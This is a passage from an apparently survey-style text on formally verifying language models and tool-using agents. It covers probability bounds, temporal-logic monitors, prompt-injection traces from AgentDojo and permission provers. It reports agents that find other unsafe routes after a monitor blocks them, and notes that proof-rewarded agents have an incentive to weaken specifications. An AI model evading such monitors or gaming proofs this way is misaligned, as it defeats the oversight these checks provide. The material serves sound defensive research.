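The second interval proves that the model can write a misordered plan, but a computed value of 0 would not rule one out. If "grind" had a probability of 0.04 as the first token, the program would divert it and find no misordered plans, although the model would write "grind, cast, end" with a probability of 0.036. The upper limit would still hold, so the program could report that the probability of a misordered plan is at most the diverted probability.

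Sampling gives almost any text some chance of being generated, so the size of the lower limit on the probability is more informative than the fact that it is above 0.

### A manufacturing planner with perfect test results

The first case study is a small planner that Stathatos and colleagues had trained, a four-layer version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. It reads six features of a part, such as its geometry and surface finish, and writes a sequence of manufacturing operations. The features can describe only 7,840 different parts. The rule is that each plan starts with exactly one operation that gives the part its shape, followed by any cutting operations and then any finishing ones.

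Spieker and colleagues had eight versions of the planner, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. They built a chain for every test part and every version, 37,554 in all, and PRISM completed 262,878 checks on a laptop without an error. PRISM used its explicit-state engine, so the method is formal but not symbolic. A decision diagram would probably have had little to merge, because the network computes separate probabilities for each prefix.

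| Training data | Greedy plan matches the reference | Average probability diverted | Parts with a proven 90% chance of correct order | Average states per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.872 | 0% | 934 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.371 | 0.4% | 55 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.155 | 25.2% | 16 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.093 | 57.6% | 16 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.051 | 97.1% | 16 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.026 | 100% | 18 |

With 15% of the data, the planner matched the reference for every test part, yet over 9% of its probability went to outputs that greedy decoding never produces. A user who samples plans would see some of these outputs, but the chain doesn't show whether they are bad, because the program never examined them. For the version with 70% of the data, Spieker and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5% to 0.01%, which reduced the share of probability on unexamined outputs only from 2.5% to 1.9%. They describe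 the remainder as probability spread over valid alternatives, which may be right but can't be confirmed without exploring those branches.

The program found no misordered plans from the 10% version onwards, so the rise in the fourth column from 25% to 97% comes entirely from the shrinking share of unexplored probability. For the 10% version, misordered plans could still have an average probability of up to 0.155.

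The 1% version did produce violations. For the part with the highest risk, its most probable misordered plan has a probability of 0.0035 and starts with five-axis grinding, a finishing operation. Greedy decoding would never produce this plan, but sampling plans for that part would produce it about once in 290 attempts.

Refinement helped least where the interval was widest. After five rounds on 50 parts, the median diverted probability fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% version, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version. The weakest planner spreads its probability over so many small branches that expanding five at a time makes little difference.

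The same chains can help choose how to use the planner. For the 30% and 70% versions, at least 97% of parts kept their proven 90% chance of correct order at temperatures up to 1, but the share dropped sharply at 1.3. A low temperature also helps if someone draws several plans and keeps one that passes the check. If one sample passes with probability p, at least one of ten passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. For the 1% version, this probability averaged 1.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.52 at 1. A correctly ordered plan may still be wrong for the part. The chance that ten samples at the lower temperature included the reference plan was 0.56, not much better than the 0.47 for greedy decoding.

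### A molecule generator

The second case study used a version of GPT-2 with 87 million parameters that writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The model's vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, roughly 50 times as many as the planner's. Each of the 200 prompts gave the first one or two atoms of a molecule, and RDKit, a chemistry program, checked whether each finished string described a possible molecule.

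The chains had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most. Building one took about eight minutes and checking it took 43 seconds. For 181 of the 200 prompts, the model could write at least one finished string that RDKit rejected. For 110 prompts, the program found no valid molecule, which again doesn't prove that the model can't write one.

For the other 90 prompts, finished strings together had an average probability of 0.248 and valid molecules 0.084, so about two thirds of the probability of finished strings belonged to impossible molecules. However, three quarters of the probability never reached a finished string. Spieker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the limit of 20 tokens, but this doesn't fit their figures, since the "truncated" sink received an average of only 0.018 over all 200 prompts. Most of the missing probability must have gone to the other sinks. If little of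 it was in "invalid", the true average for valid molecules could be anywhere from 0.08 to about 0.8.

### Flat distributions and long outputs

The method works well on the better-trained planners because they assign nearly all the probability to one token at each step. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely at the first step, each would have a probability of 0.1%, so a threshold of 0.5% would divert all of them and the interval would run from 0 to 1.

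*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMChecker, an earlier tool by the same team. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum. The team gave several models the opening "The player won because" and checked whether the next five tokens leaned towards male or female terms. With the same settings, the resulting chain had 94 states for Gemma-7B but about 260,000 for Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B chain took over 13 hours to build and check.

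For Mistral, the computed probability was 0.0365 for male terms and 0.003 for female terms. But the settings kept 80% of the probability at each step, so up to two thirds could be missing after five steps (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), or more where the limit of 15 tokens applied first. The true probability could therefore be higher for female terms than for male terms.

The same problem gets worse as the text gets longer. Keeping 99% of the probability at each step guarantees 92% of the total after eight tokens, but less than 1% after 500. The number of branches also grows exponentially. Even two choices per step give 2^100 texts after 100 tokens, or about 10^30.

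A better search order can delay this. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) present a tool that always expands the most probable unfinished prefix next. They prove that no other order can resolve every prefix above a given probability in fewer runs of the network. The tool keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of an acceptable answer, so a user can stop it at any time. In one example, a model answers a request to list files with a shell command, which must not delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the network, the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.58 and 0.91. If the tool rejects an answer as soon as a forbidden command appears, it needs only five runs and the upper limit falls to 0.83.

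Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. As with COOL-MC, a larger network makes each query slower but doesn't enlarge the tree. The researchers limited responses to 32 tokens, about two sentences, and called a prompt safe if the response passes a check with a probability of at least 90%, and risky otherwise. In the test for insecure code, BEAVER left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. For toxic text, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that adds up the probabilities of sampled responses.

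Many current models write reasoning far beyond that limit before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed these cases. The result covers 50 samples of reasoning for each of ten prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in general.

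### Properties that depend on a judge

Correct order is an exact rule, and RDKit gives a definite result for a molecule, but no exact rule defines "harmful". A researcher has to choose a judge, which can be a word list, a trained classifier or another language model. The certified interval is then for the probability that the judge labels a text harmful, and it doesn't correct for the judge's errors.

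*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge and tested four open models that all refused 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. In the trees built from sampling probabilities, harmful continuations had an average probability of 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The trees were only eight tokens deep, with at most two choices per step, so the judge mostly assessed how responses began. The figure for Llama is also a lower limit, because more harmful text could lie outside the tree. Still, prompts with higher probabilities of harm in the trees tended to produce harmful text more often in separate samples judged by a different classifier, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

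Tree search improves on sampling most clearly when the outputs in question are rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) direct the search towards branches where the network's internal activity resembles that of known harmful responses. The result is sound even if this guidance is wrong, because the program adds up the real probabilities of the harmful texts it finds. In one test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so it could show only that their probability was at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10^-7.

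The true value could be anywhere between those two numbers. Another proven lower limit was around 10^-34, and nobody would ever see an output with a probability that small. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

### Covering more than one prompt

Each chain covers a single prompt. The planner has only 7,840 possible inputs, so someone could check them all, but nobody can list every prompt people might send to a chatbot. Results don't carry over reliably between similar prompts. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms and found that "athlete" and "champ" led to male terms much more often than "contestant" did.

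The usual remedy is to sample prompts, which turns the proof into a statistical statement. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts from a set designed to make models reveal private email addresses. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in that set were risky for each of the five models. This figure does not apply to ordinary use. *Lumos* (2025) also samples prompts, and its bounds can be very wide. For one request to a Llama model, the proven probability of a safe response was between 0.04 and 0.95. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on risk, as scored by a guardrail model.

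*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to limit the probability that a system produces a particular unwanted text, whatever the user writes. Because the limit applies to each text separately, even a small limit is weak protection against a broad category of texts. If a trillion unwanted texts each have a probability of up to 10^-12, their total probability could still be close to 1.

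### Merging prefixes into an automaton

An automaton merges two prefixes into one state if the model continues them in exactly the same way, while a tree keeps them apart. For example, if a planner's next step doesn't depend on how many milling operations it has already written, one state with a loop can replace a long branch of the tree. The automaton can describe texts of any length, and standard model checkers can analyze it.

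Researchers have tried to learn such automata by querying networks. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) covers the theory of grouping similar prefixes. Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, extracted automata from trained networks by querying the probabilities of whole strings. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, adapted the learning method to models whose output is restricted by a grammar or a token limit. If an automaton only approximates the network, a proof about the automaton doesn't carry over to the network without an error bound, whereas the tree always gives a valid interval.

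*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to convert a single-layer transformer into a weighted automaton. The method uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the model's output for the two combined. The fewer independent rows the table has, the smaller the automaton. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the texts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, it would have about 10^20 cells.

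An exact automaton may be too large to build. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that some simplified transformers, in which attention selects a single position, need automata that are doubly exponentially larger. The proof uses transformers that can count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10^308 for N = 10. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, under standard assumptions.

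Trained networks may be far simpler than these constructions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on a single artificial task often contain a short, readable program that the paper's method can extract. It is still unknown whether language models, which learn many tasks at once, contain a similar program for each.

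## Checking the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it use tools. At each step the model writes a tool call, such as a request to look up an order or send an email. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's prompt. People who check such an agent therefore usually study the sequence of tool calls rather than the network or the probabilities of its words.

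Checking only an agent's final answer can miss a deviation in how the agent reached it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about computer code. In one run the agent searches the code, reads a file and then answers. In the other it gives the same answer from memory, without opening any files. Both runs pass a test that compares answers, but the second breaks the rule "search before you answer".

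Most of a call's content is irrelevant to any one rule, so a checker can reduce the whole history to a few facts, such as whether the user has authenticated and whether data has been sent, much as three bits described the office assistant. The check then doesn't depend on the language model's size or require its weights. However, the checker can't detect anything that the chosen facts leave out.

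### From a rule to an automaton

Suppose a customer-service agent has two rules:

- It may fetch personal data only after it has authenticated the user.
- After it fetches personal data, it must anonymise the data within three steps.

A program can turn each rule into an automaton, which has a current state and a fixed next state for every kind of tool call. The first automaton has three states. It starts in "locked", authentication moves it to "open", and a fetch in "locked" moves it to "violated". The second has five: "idle", a countdown from 3 to 1, and "violated". Both move one step with each tool call:

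| Tool call | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| search the help pages | locked | idle |
| authenticate the user | open | idle |
| fetch personal data | open | 3 steps left |
| summarise | open | 2 steps left |
| translate | open | 1 step left |
| send the report | open | violated |

The monitor stores only the two current states, so checking each new call takes two table lookups, however long the trace is. If the monitor checks the last call before that call runs, it can block it, because only anonymising would comply with the second rule at that point.

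*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) translates seven kinds of rule in this way. The automaton for a ban on one action needs two states, and the automaton for a deadline of k steps needs k + 2. An automaton for two rules together needs at most the product of their numbers of states, which is 15 here. "A review eventually follows every draft" is a liveness property, so no finite trace can violate it. The paper's language therefore requires the review to come before the next draft, which makes a violation detectable in a finite trace.

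### All paths through a workflow

A monitor checks only the run it observes, so checking every possible run requires a model of what the agent could do. *AgentVerify* (2026) treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", which, like the office assistant, may choose any call that the surrounding program allows in the current state. If no sequence of these calls breaks a rule, no reply from the language model can break it, whatever the prompt. The proof still holds if the language model is replaced, as long as the surrounding program stays the same.

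Model checking an agent's actions works only if the surrounding program restricts them. If every tool is available at every moment, the formal model contains runs that break almost any rule, and the checker will find one. Many developers do restrict their agents by writing them as workflow graphs, whose nodes are steps and whose edges show which step can come next.

Agentproof, a tool by Xavier and colleagues, extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks. It pairs each node with a state of the rule's automaton and searches the pairs reachable from the start. Suppose new customers go through authentication before the agent fetches their data, but a branch for returning customers leads straight to the fetch. The search reaches the fetch with the first automaton in its "violated" state, and the path along that branch is the counterexample.

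This is full model checking, but it is explicit-state, and a symbolic method would gain nothing at this size. The team tested 15 rules on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, and the largest search had 24 pairs. Ten random traces per workflow missed one violation that Agentproof found, a path on which no human review followed a draft email. Other checks on the graph found structural faults in five workflows, including an email agent whose drafting step led to no further step. The team wrote the workflows itself and included faults on purpose, so these counts don't indicate how common such faults are in practice.

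Agentproof treats every branch as possible, so it can report a path that the real conditions rule out. The team did not measure how often this happens. Some frameworks also let an agent change its own workflow during a run, and a proof about the original workflow doesn't cover the changed version.

The experiment in *AgentVerify* is much weaker evidence for checking all runs, because it used recorded traces. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo went through 15 artificial scenarios. Analysis of the complete traces found the violation in 13 scenarios, simple conditions on each separate action found it in 12, and the live monitor found it in one. The difference between the first two results is not statistically significant.

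### Checking each call before it runs

A monitor that sees a call before the program executes it can prevent a violation as well as report it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that does this with an SMT solver. In one example from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. Under an existing guardrail that used a second language model as a judge, the agent showed the order details without first confirming the customer's identity.

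The rule in Agent-C requires an earlier call that looked up the user. That call must have succeeded, and the user it found must own the order. The last condition concerns the shop's database, which Agent-C queries during the check. The system works as follows:

1. It reads the tool call as the language model writes it.
2. It adds the call to the trace so far and translates the rule into a formula about that trace.
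3. The solver determines whether the extended trace complies with the rule.
4. If it doesn't, the system makes the rejected choice less likely and has the language model try again, up to a fixed number of times.

With an open model, the system can redo a single argument of a call. If the model is closed, the system has to request a whole new call, because companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the word probabilities. In both cases the solver examines a single trace and proves nothing about other runs.

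On the τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The system never executes a call that breaks a written rule, so its design should guarantee the 100%. The share of tasks that the agent completed within the rules is more informative. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, it rose from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks. With the same model, AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules, reached 37.4%, and the language-model judge reached 9.6%. Much of Agent-C's advantage probably comes from helping the agent find a permitted call.

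Elkoussy and Perez use temporal rules to grade an agent as well as to restrict it. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If three rules have weights 3, 1 and 1, an agent that breaks one of the lighter rules scores 0.8, and one that breaks only the heaviest scores 0.4. Unlike a language model judge's opinion, the score is always the same for the same trace, but it depends on weights that a person chose.

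The program can also enforce the same rules during a run. It adds each proposed call to the trace so far and executes the call only if the extended trace doesn't definitely break a rule. It can check a rule such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" only when the run ends.

Seven open models were tested on 12 types of procedure that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools had names like "tool_a" and did simple arithmetic, so that general knowledge could not help. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. When the program blocked a bad call and gave a warning, compliance improved for five models, with the largest gains for the weakest. The other two, both strong models, did slightly worse. Four models did worst in a stricter setting that ended the run after three violations of the same rule, because they had no chance to recover.

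The compliance score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 examples, using the score as half of the reward. On procedures that were not in the training data, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. Training does not guarantee compliance, so a developer would still need the monitor to prevent violations.

### Replaying recorded attacks

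Researchers can test a monitor on traces that others have recorded, without running an agent themselves. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with three public collections. AgentDojo contains runs in which someone has planted instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains chains of individually harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe runs from many settings.

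The team wrote its rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with time limits and with variables for data such as names and account numbers. The five general rules require an earlier approval for destructive actions, for switching off protections, for payments, for sending data out and for changing the settings of a device. The first reads

G ∀a (destructive(a) → once approved(a))

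where "once" means at this moment or some earlier one. A program called MonPoly checked the traces of AgentDojo's GPT-4o agent and the STAC chains against these rules:

| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe runs | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe runs | 270 | 16.3% |

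The monitoring software is unlikely to be a source of error, because two other monitors flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. One has a machine-checked correctness proof, and the other uses BDDs to represent sets of data values. The figure for R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe runs involve harmful content, such as bad advice or private information in a reply, while the sequence of calls looks normal.

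The false alarms would be a serious problem in daily use. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack and the AgentDojo rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 400 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. The paper attributes these false alarms to the recordings, in which the user writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything later. A rule against "a payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, just as a list of forbidden words would.

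A rule that uses data from earlier in the trace does better. Consider two banking runs that both read the inbox, list past transactions and send money. In the first, the user has paid the recipient before, so the account number is in the list of transactions. In the second, the number appears only in the text of an email that an attacker wrote. The last call looks the same in both runs, but a rule that allows transfers only to known payees separates them:

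| Rule for bank transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44% |
| Any transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24% |

The team had only 25 harmless banking runs for this agent, so it combined 700 runs from all the agents in the collection. The new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a general rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. These are the cases where a live monitor could have intervened in time, though the replay can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

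Better recordings would allow tests of stronger rules. None of the three collections has real timestamps, so the team could test rules such as "consent within the last 24 hours" only on logs it had written itself. Recorded approvals are easier to obtain. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything, because τ-bench's instructions tell the agent to ask. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection rates.

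### Predicting a violation

A rule automaton reacts only when a call breaks the rule, which may be too late to prevent harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot turns on the stove and the user then asks it to fetch a package, the risk rises before any rule is broken.

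ProbGuard estimates this risk from past runs:

1. It reduces each moment of a recorded run to a few yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.
2. It counts how often each combination of facts follows each other one, which gives a Markov chain. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on 31 times, so the estimated probability is about 17%. To avoid treating a possible but unseen step as impossible, the program can add 1 to the count of every step that makes sense.
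3. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state.
4. During a run, the monitor looks up the current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The lookup took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. Choosing the facts still requires a person who knows the task.

The chain comes from a limited number of runs, so its probabilities contain errors. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues aim for is

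Pr( |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where p is the true probability of staying safe, p̂ is the one computed from the learned chain, ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a single property, a standard bound on sampling error asks for n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that gives 185, the low end of the range of 185 to 1,016 that Wang and colleagues report for their driving tests. An error of at most 0.01 would take 18,445 runs.

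A stronger guarantee covers many properties of the chain at once, but it can require far more data because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up. For example, suppose that at each step a car stays in the same state with probability 0.99998, crashes with probability 0.00001, and arrives safely with probability 0.00001. Its overall risk of crashing is 1/2. If the learned chain gives the crash a probability of 0.00002 per step, the computed risk is 2/3, so an error of one in 100,000 changes the result by 17 percentage points. The stronger guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks and was impractical for driving.

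The experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario. By the formula above, 30 runs allow an error of about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the guarantee did not apply. Wang and colleagues chose the small number deliberately, to see whether the warnings would be useful anyway. They tested an agent based on GPT-4o mini on simulated household tasks:

| Response to a low probability of staying safe | Unsafe | Task completed |
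|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved about four fifths of the completed tasks. It did better on both measures than stopping the agent below a threshold of 0.5. Stopping it below a threshold of 0.9 was safest but left nine out of ten tasks unfinished.

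The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. With a threshold of 0.7, one warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but this means little because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

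A learned chain can also become wrong when circumstances change. Suppose that when the stove is on, the robot breaks the rule in half of the runs in which the user requests an errand, and never otherwise. If a fifth of the recorded runs include an errand, the chain gives a 10% risk for that state. In a busier household with an errand in every run, the true risk is 50%, but the monitor still computes a 90% chance of staying safe and gives no warning at a threshold of 0.9.

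The error bound assumes that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones, so more runs from the old household would not help. A new language model, a new tool or a reworded prompt can also break that assumption. The chain further assumes that the future depends only on the recorded facts, and Wang and colleagues point out that their bound does not cover a poor choice of facts. A fixed rule such as "authenticate first" doesn't have this weakness, because it does not depend on how often anything happened before.

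*AgentGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that keeps updating its probabilities while the agent runs. Such a monitor can adapt to a lasting change, but only after observing enough of the new behaviour.

### Proving what the permissions allow

A developer can also limit an agent before it starts, by restricting which files, services and operations it can access. The list of permissions may contain many rules that interact, and a mistake in one can allow more than anyone intended. Here a solver can check every possible request at once. It looks for a solution to

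Allowed(x) ∧ ¬WithinBoundary(x)

where x stands for a request with all its details. A solution is a concrete request that the permissions allow but the boundary forbids. If there is none, the permissions stay within the boundary.

Suppose a policy gives an agent access to a calendar service and lets it read customer records. The boundary is that the agent must never write anything. The solver returns "write to the calendar", because the first rule doesn't mention the kind of operation. After the developer changes that rule to "read the calendar", the solver finds no permitted action that crosses the boundary. This symbolic check needs neither a trace nor a model of the agent's choices.

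NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running agents in isolated environments, includes a policy prover of this kind. *Policy Prover*, a guide to the tool, explains that the prover translates the policy into constraints for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. According to NVIDIA, the prover either shows that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identifies an action that exceeds it. People or AI systems can use this evidence when reviewing a policy change. A separate supervisor, outside the agent's own process, enforces the policy while the agent runs.

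Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a similar tool, also based on Z3, for policies in its Common Expression Language. The motive is that AI agents now write such policies, and an agent may write one that passes every existing test but fails on other inputs.

A permission proof holds for any language model and any prompt, provided the system enforces the policy as modelled. But it covers only what the agent can access. An agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong email, so permission proofs don't replace rules about the order and purpose of actions.

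### Blocked actions and completed tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest overview of this work so far. Its authors searched six databases in May 2026 and analysed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. One reviewer chose the studies, and three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search, with good agreement. The survey treats faulty translation of rules into logic as the main bottleneck, and such errors affect every method described here.

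Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. They cite the 65.37% reduction in the household study as an example of what it can achieve. They also define a stricter measure, the safe success rate, as the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule, so an agent that does nothing scores 0 even though it breaks no rule.

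One study in the survey tested agents on τ-bench with a monitor that blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey attributes this to agents finding other unsafe ways to continue after a refusal, and calls the loss the "verifier tax". Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe action gets through. If an agent tries ten unsafe actions in one task and the monitor stops each with probability 0.94, independently of the others, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through.

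Agent-C reports very different results on the same benchmark, where the best model completed about 75% of tasks within the rules. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the agents, rules and enforcement methods may all affect the outcome. Still, Agent-C shows that enforcement need not lead to a low rate of safe success, at least when the rules are precise and the system helps the agent find a permitted call.

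None of these figures is well established. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of nine main claims in the field with GRADE, a scale from medical research, and gave seven of them the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. Each of the seven depends on one or two studies in a narrow area. They also rated 12 of the 38 studies in their survey as having a high risk of bias and only six as having a low risk.

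## What a proof about a model says about the real system

Suppose a solver proves that an agent's permissions never let it read the payroll database. The agent may still see everyone's salary if a nightly job copies the database to a shared folder that nobody included in the model. The proof is correct, but the model doesn't match the system, which is called the model gap. Or the model may be accurate, but the specification protects only the database and not the emails that quote salaries from it. Then the specification doesn't match what the operator wanted, which is called the specification gap.

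Every formal result depends on the model matching the real system and the formula matching the intended requirement. A model checker can't confirm either match, because its only inputs are the model and the formula. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. For formal evidence in a safety case, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for both a sound proof and a verified model that corresponds to the implemented system.

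### Checking a model against logs

Raft is a protocol that keeps identical copies of a list of entries on several computers, so that a service survives if some of them fail. The computers elect a leader, which sends new entries to the others, and an entry becomes final once a majority has stored it. Researchers have specified Raft formally and proved it correct, but Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports that the software-testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested. The bugs broke Raft's main guarantee, that no two computers ever apply different entries at the same position. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) explains that many implementations depart from the assumptions of the proof, redesign parts of the protocol for speed, or add extensions that nobody has verified.

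Trace validation can find such differences. Engineers add logging to the real program and record some runs. For each log, a model checker searches for a run of the model that matches it. If there is none, the program has done something that the model rules out.

The repaired office assistant, for example, can send only if it has read nothing or has approval. Suppose its log records reading and sending, but approvals happen in another program and appear only as "unrecorded action". The log "read, unrecorded action, send" matches the model, because the unrecorded action could be an approval. If the log is "read, send", there is no match, so either the real assistant leaked a record or the model is wrong, perhaps because it leaves out a standing approval that some staff have. An engineer has to work out which. Gaps in the log weaken the test, because if the unrecorded action was a second read,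 the log still matches even though the assistant leaked a record.

In November 2026 Antithesis applied this to two widely used Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp. Claude Fable 5.2 used their source code to write a model of each in TLA+, a specification language. People reviewed the safety properties and decided which features to model. The team then alternated between model checking, test runs and attempts at a proof, each of which exposed bugs in the code or errors in the model. They stopped when they could prove the model correct and every test run matched it. The final proofs show that, with the fixes in place, both designs satisfy Raft's core safety properties for the features modelled.

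These proofs cover every run of the models, but the evidence that the models match the libraries comes only from the runs the team tested. If one run in a million departs from the model, 10,000 test runs have a 99% chance of missing it. Logs from real use add evidence. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes how the monitoring company Datadog constantly compares its live systems with TLA+ specifications. The comparison uncovered a subtle bug that ordinary testing had not exposed. Engineers can also use the model to test the program. The TLA+ documentation's *Trace validation* page mentions that in the CCF project it was straightforward to turn the model's counterexamples into test inputs for the real program.

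Such checks are more important when an AI system writes the model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that when researchers asked for a model of etcd's Raft library, Claude returned more or less the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little in common with etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, servers kept every vote they had received, while in the real code a new vote replaces the old one. Specifications written by the leading language models scored almost 100% on syntax but only around 46% on conformance to the code.

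For a language-model agent, trace validation can test the formal model of the surrounding program. The language model itself needs less checking if the formal model does not restrict which calls the language model can choose.

### From plain language to a formula

People usually state their requirements in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formulas. For example, someone could plausibly translate the rule "never share a record without approval" as "no record is sent before the first approval", but this lets one approval cover every later record. A model checker could correctly prove this formula for an assistant that gets approval once and then sends a hundred other records.

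Language models make many errors of this kind. Dantas and colleagues report results for translating plain language into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although such translations usually have valid syntax. The result comes from a single benchmark, and newer models may do better. But the same problem appears in mathematics, where Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal statements compiled in 89.5% of cases but captured the intended meaning in only 60.5%.

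A mistranslation can turn a false claim into a provable one. In one example, the claim is "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", which is false because 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5 = 45. A program trained to formalise mathematics translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement is true for the same reason that "every request gets an answer" is true when no request ever arrives.

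A solver can catch this error by checking whether the assumptions can all be true together. Engineers can also test a formula on sample runs already labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Neither check helps with situations nobody thought of. Asking another language model to review the translation is not reliable either. In a study of specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs, language-model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove.

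### The case for guaranteed safe AI

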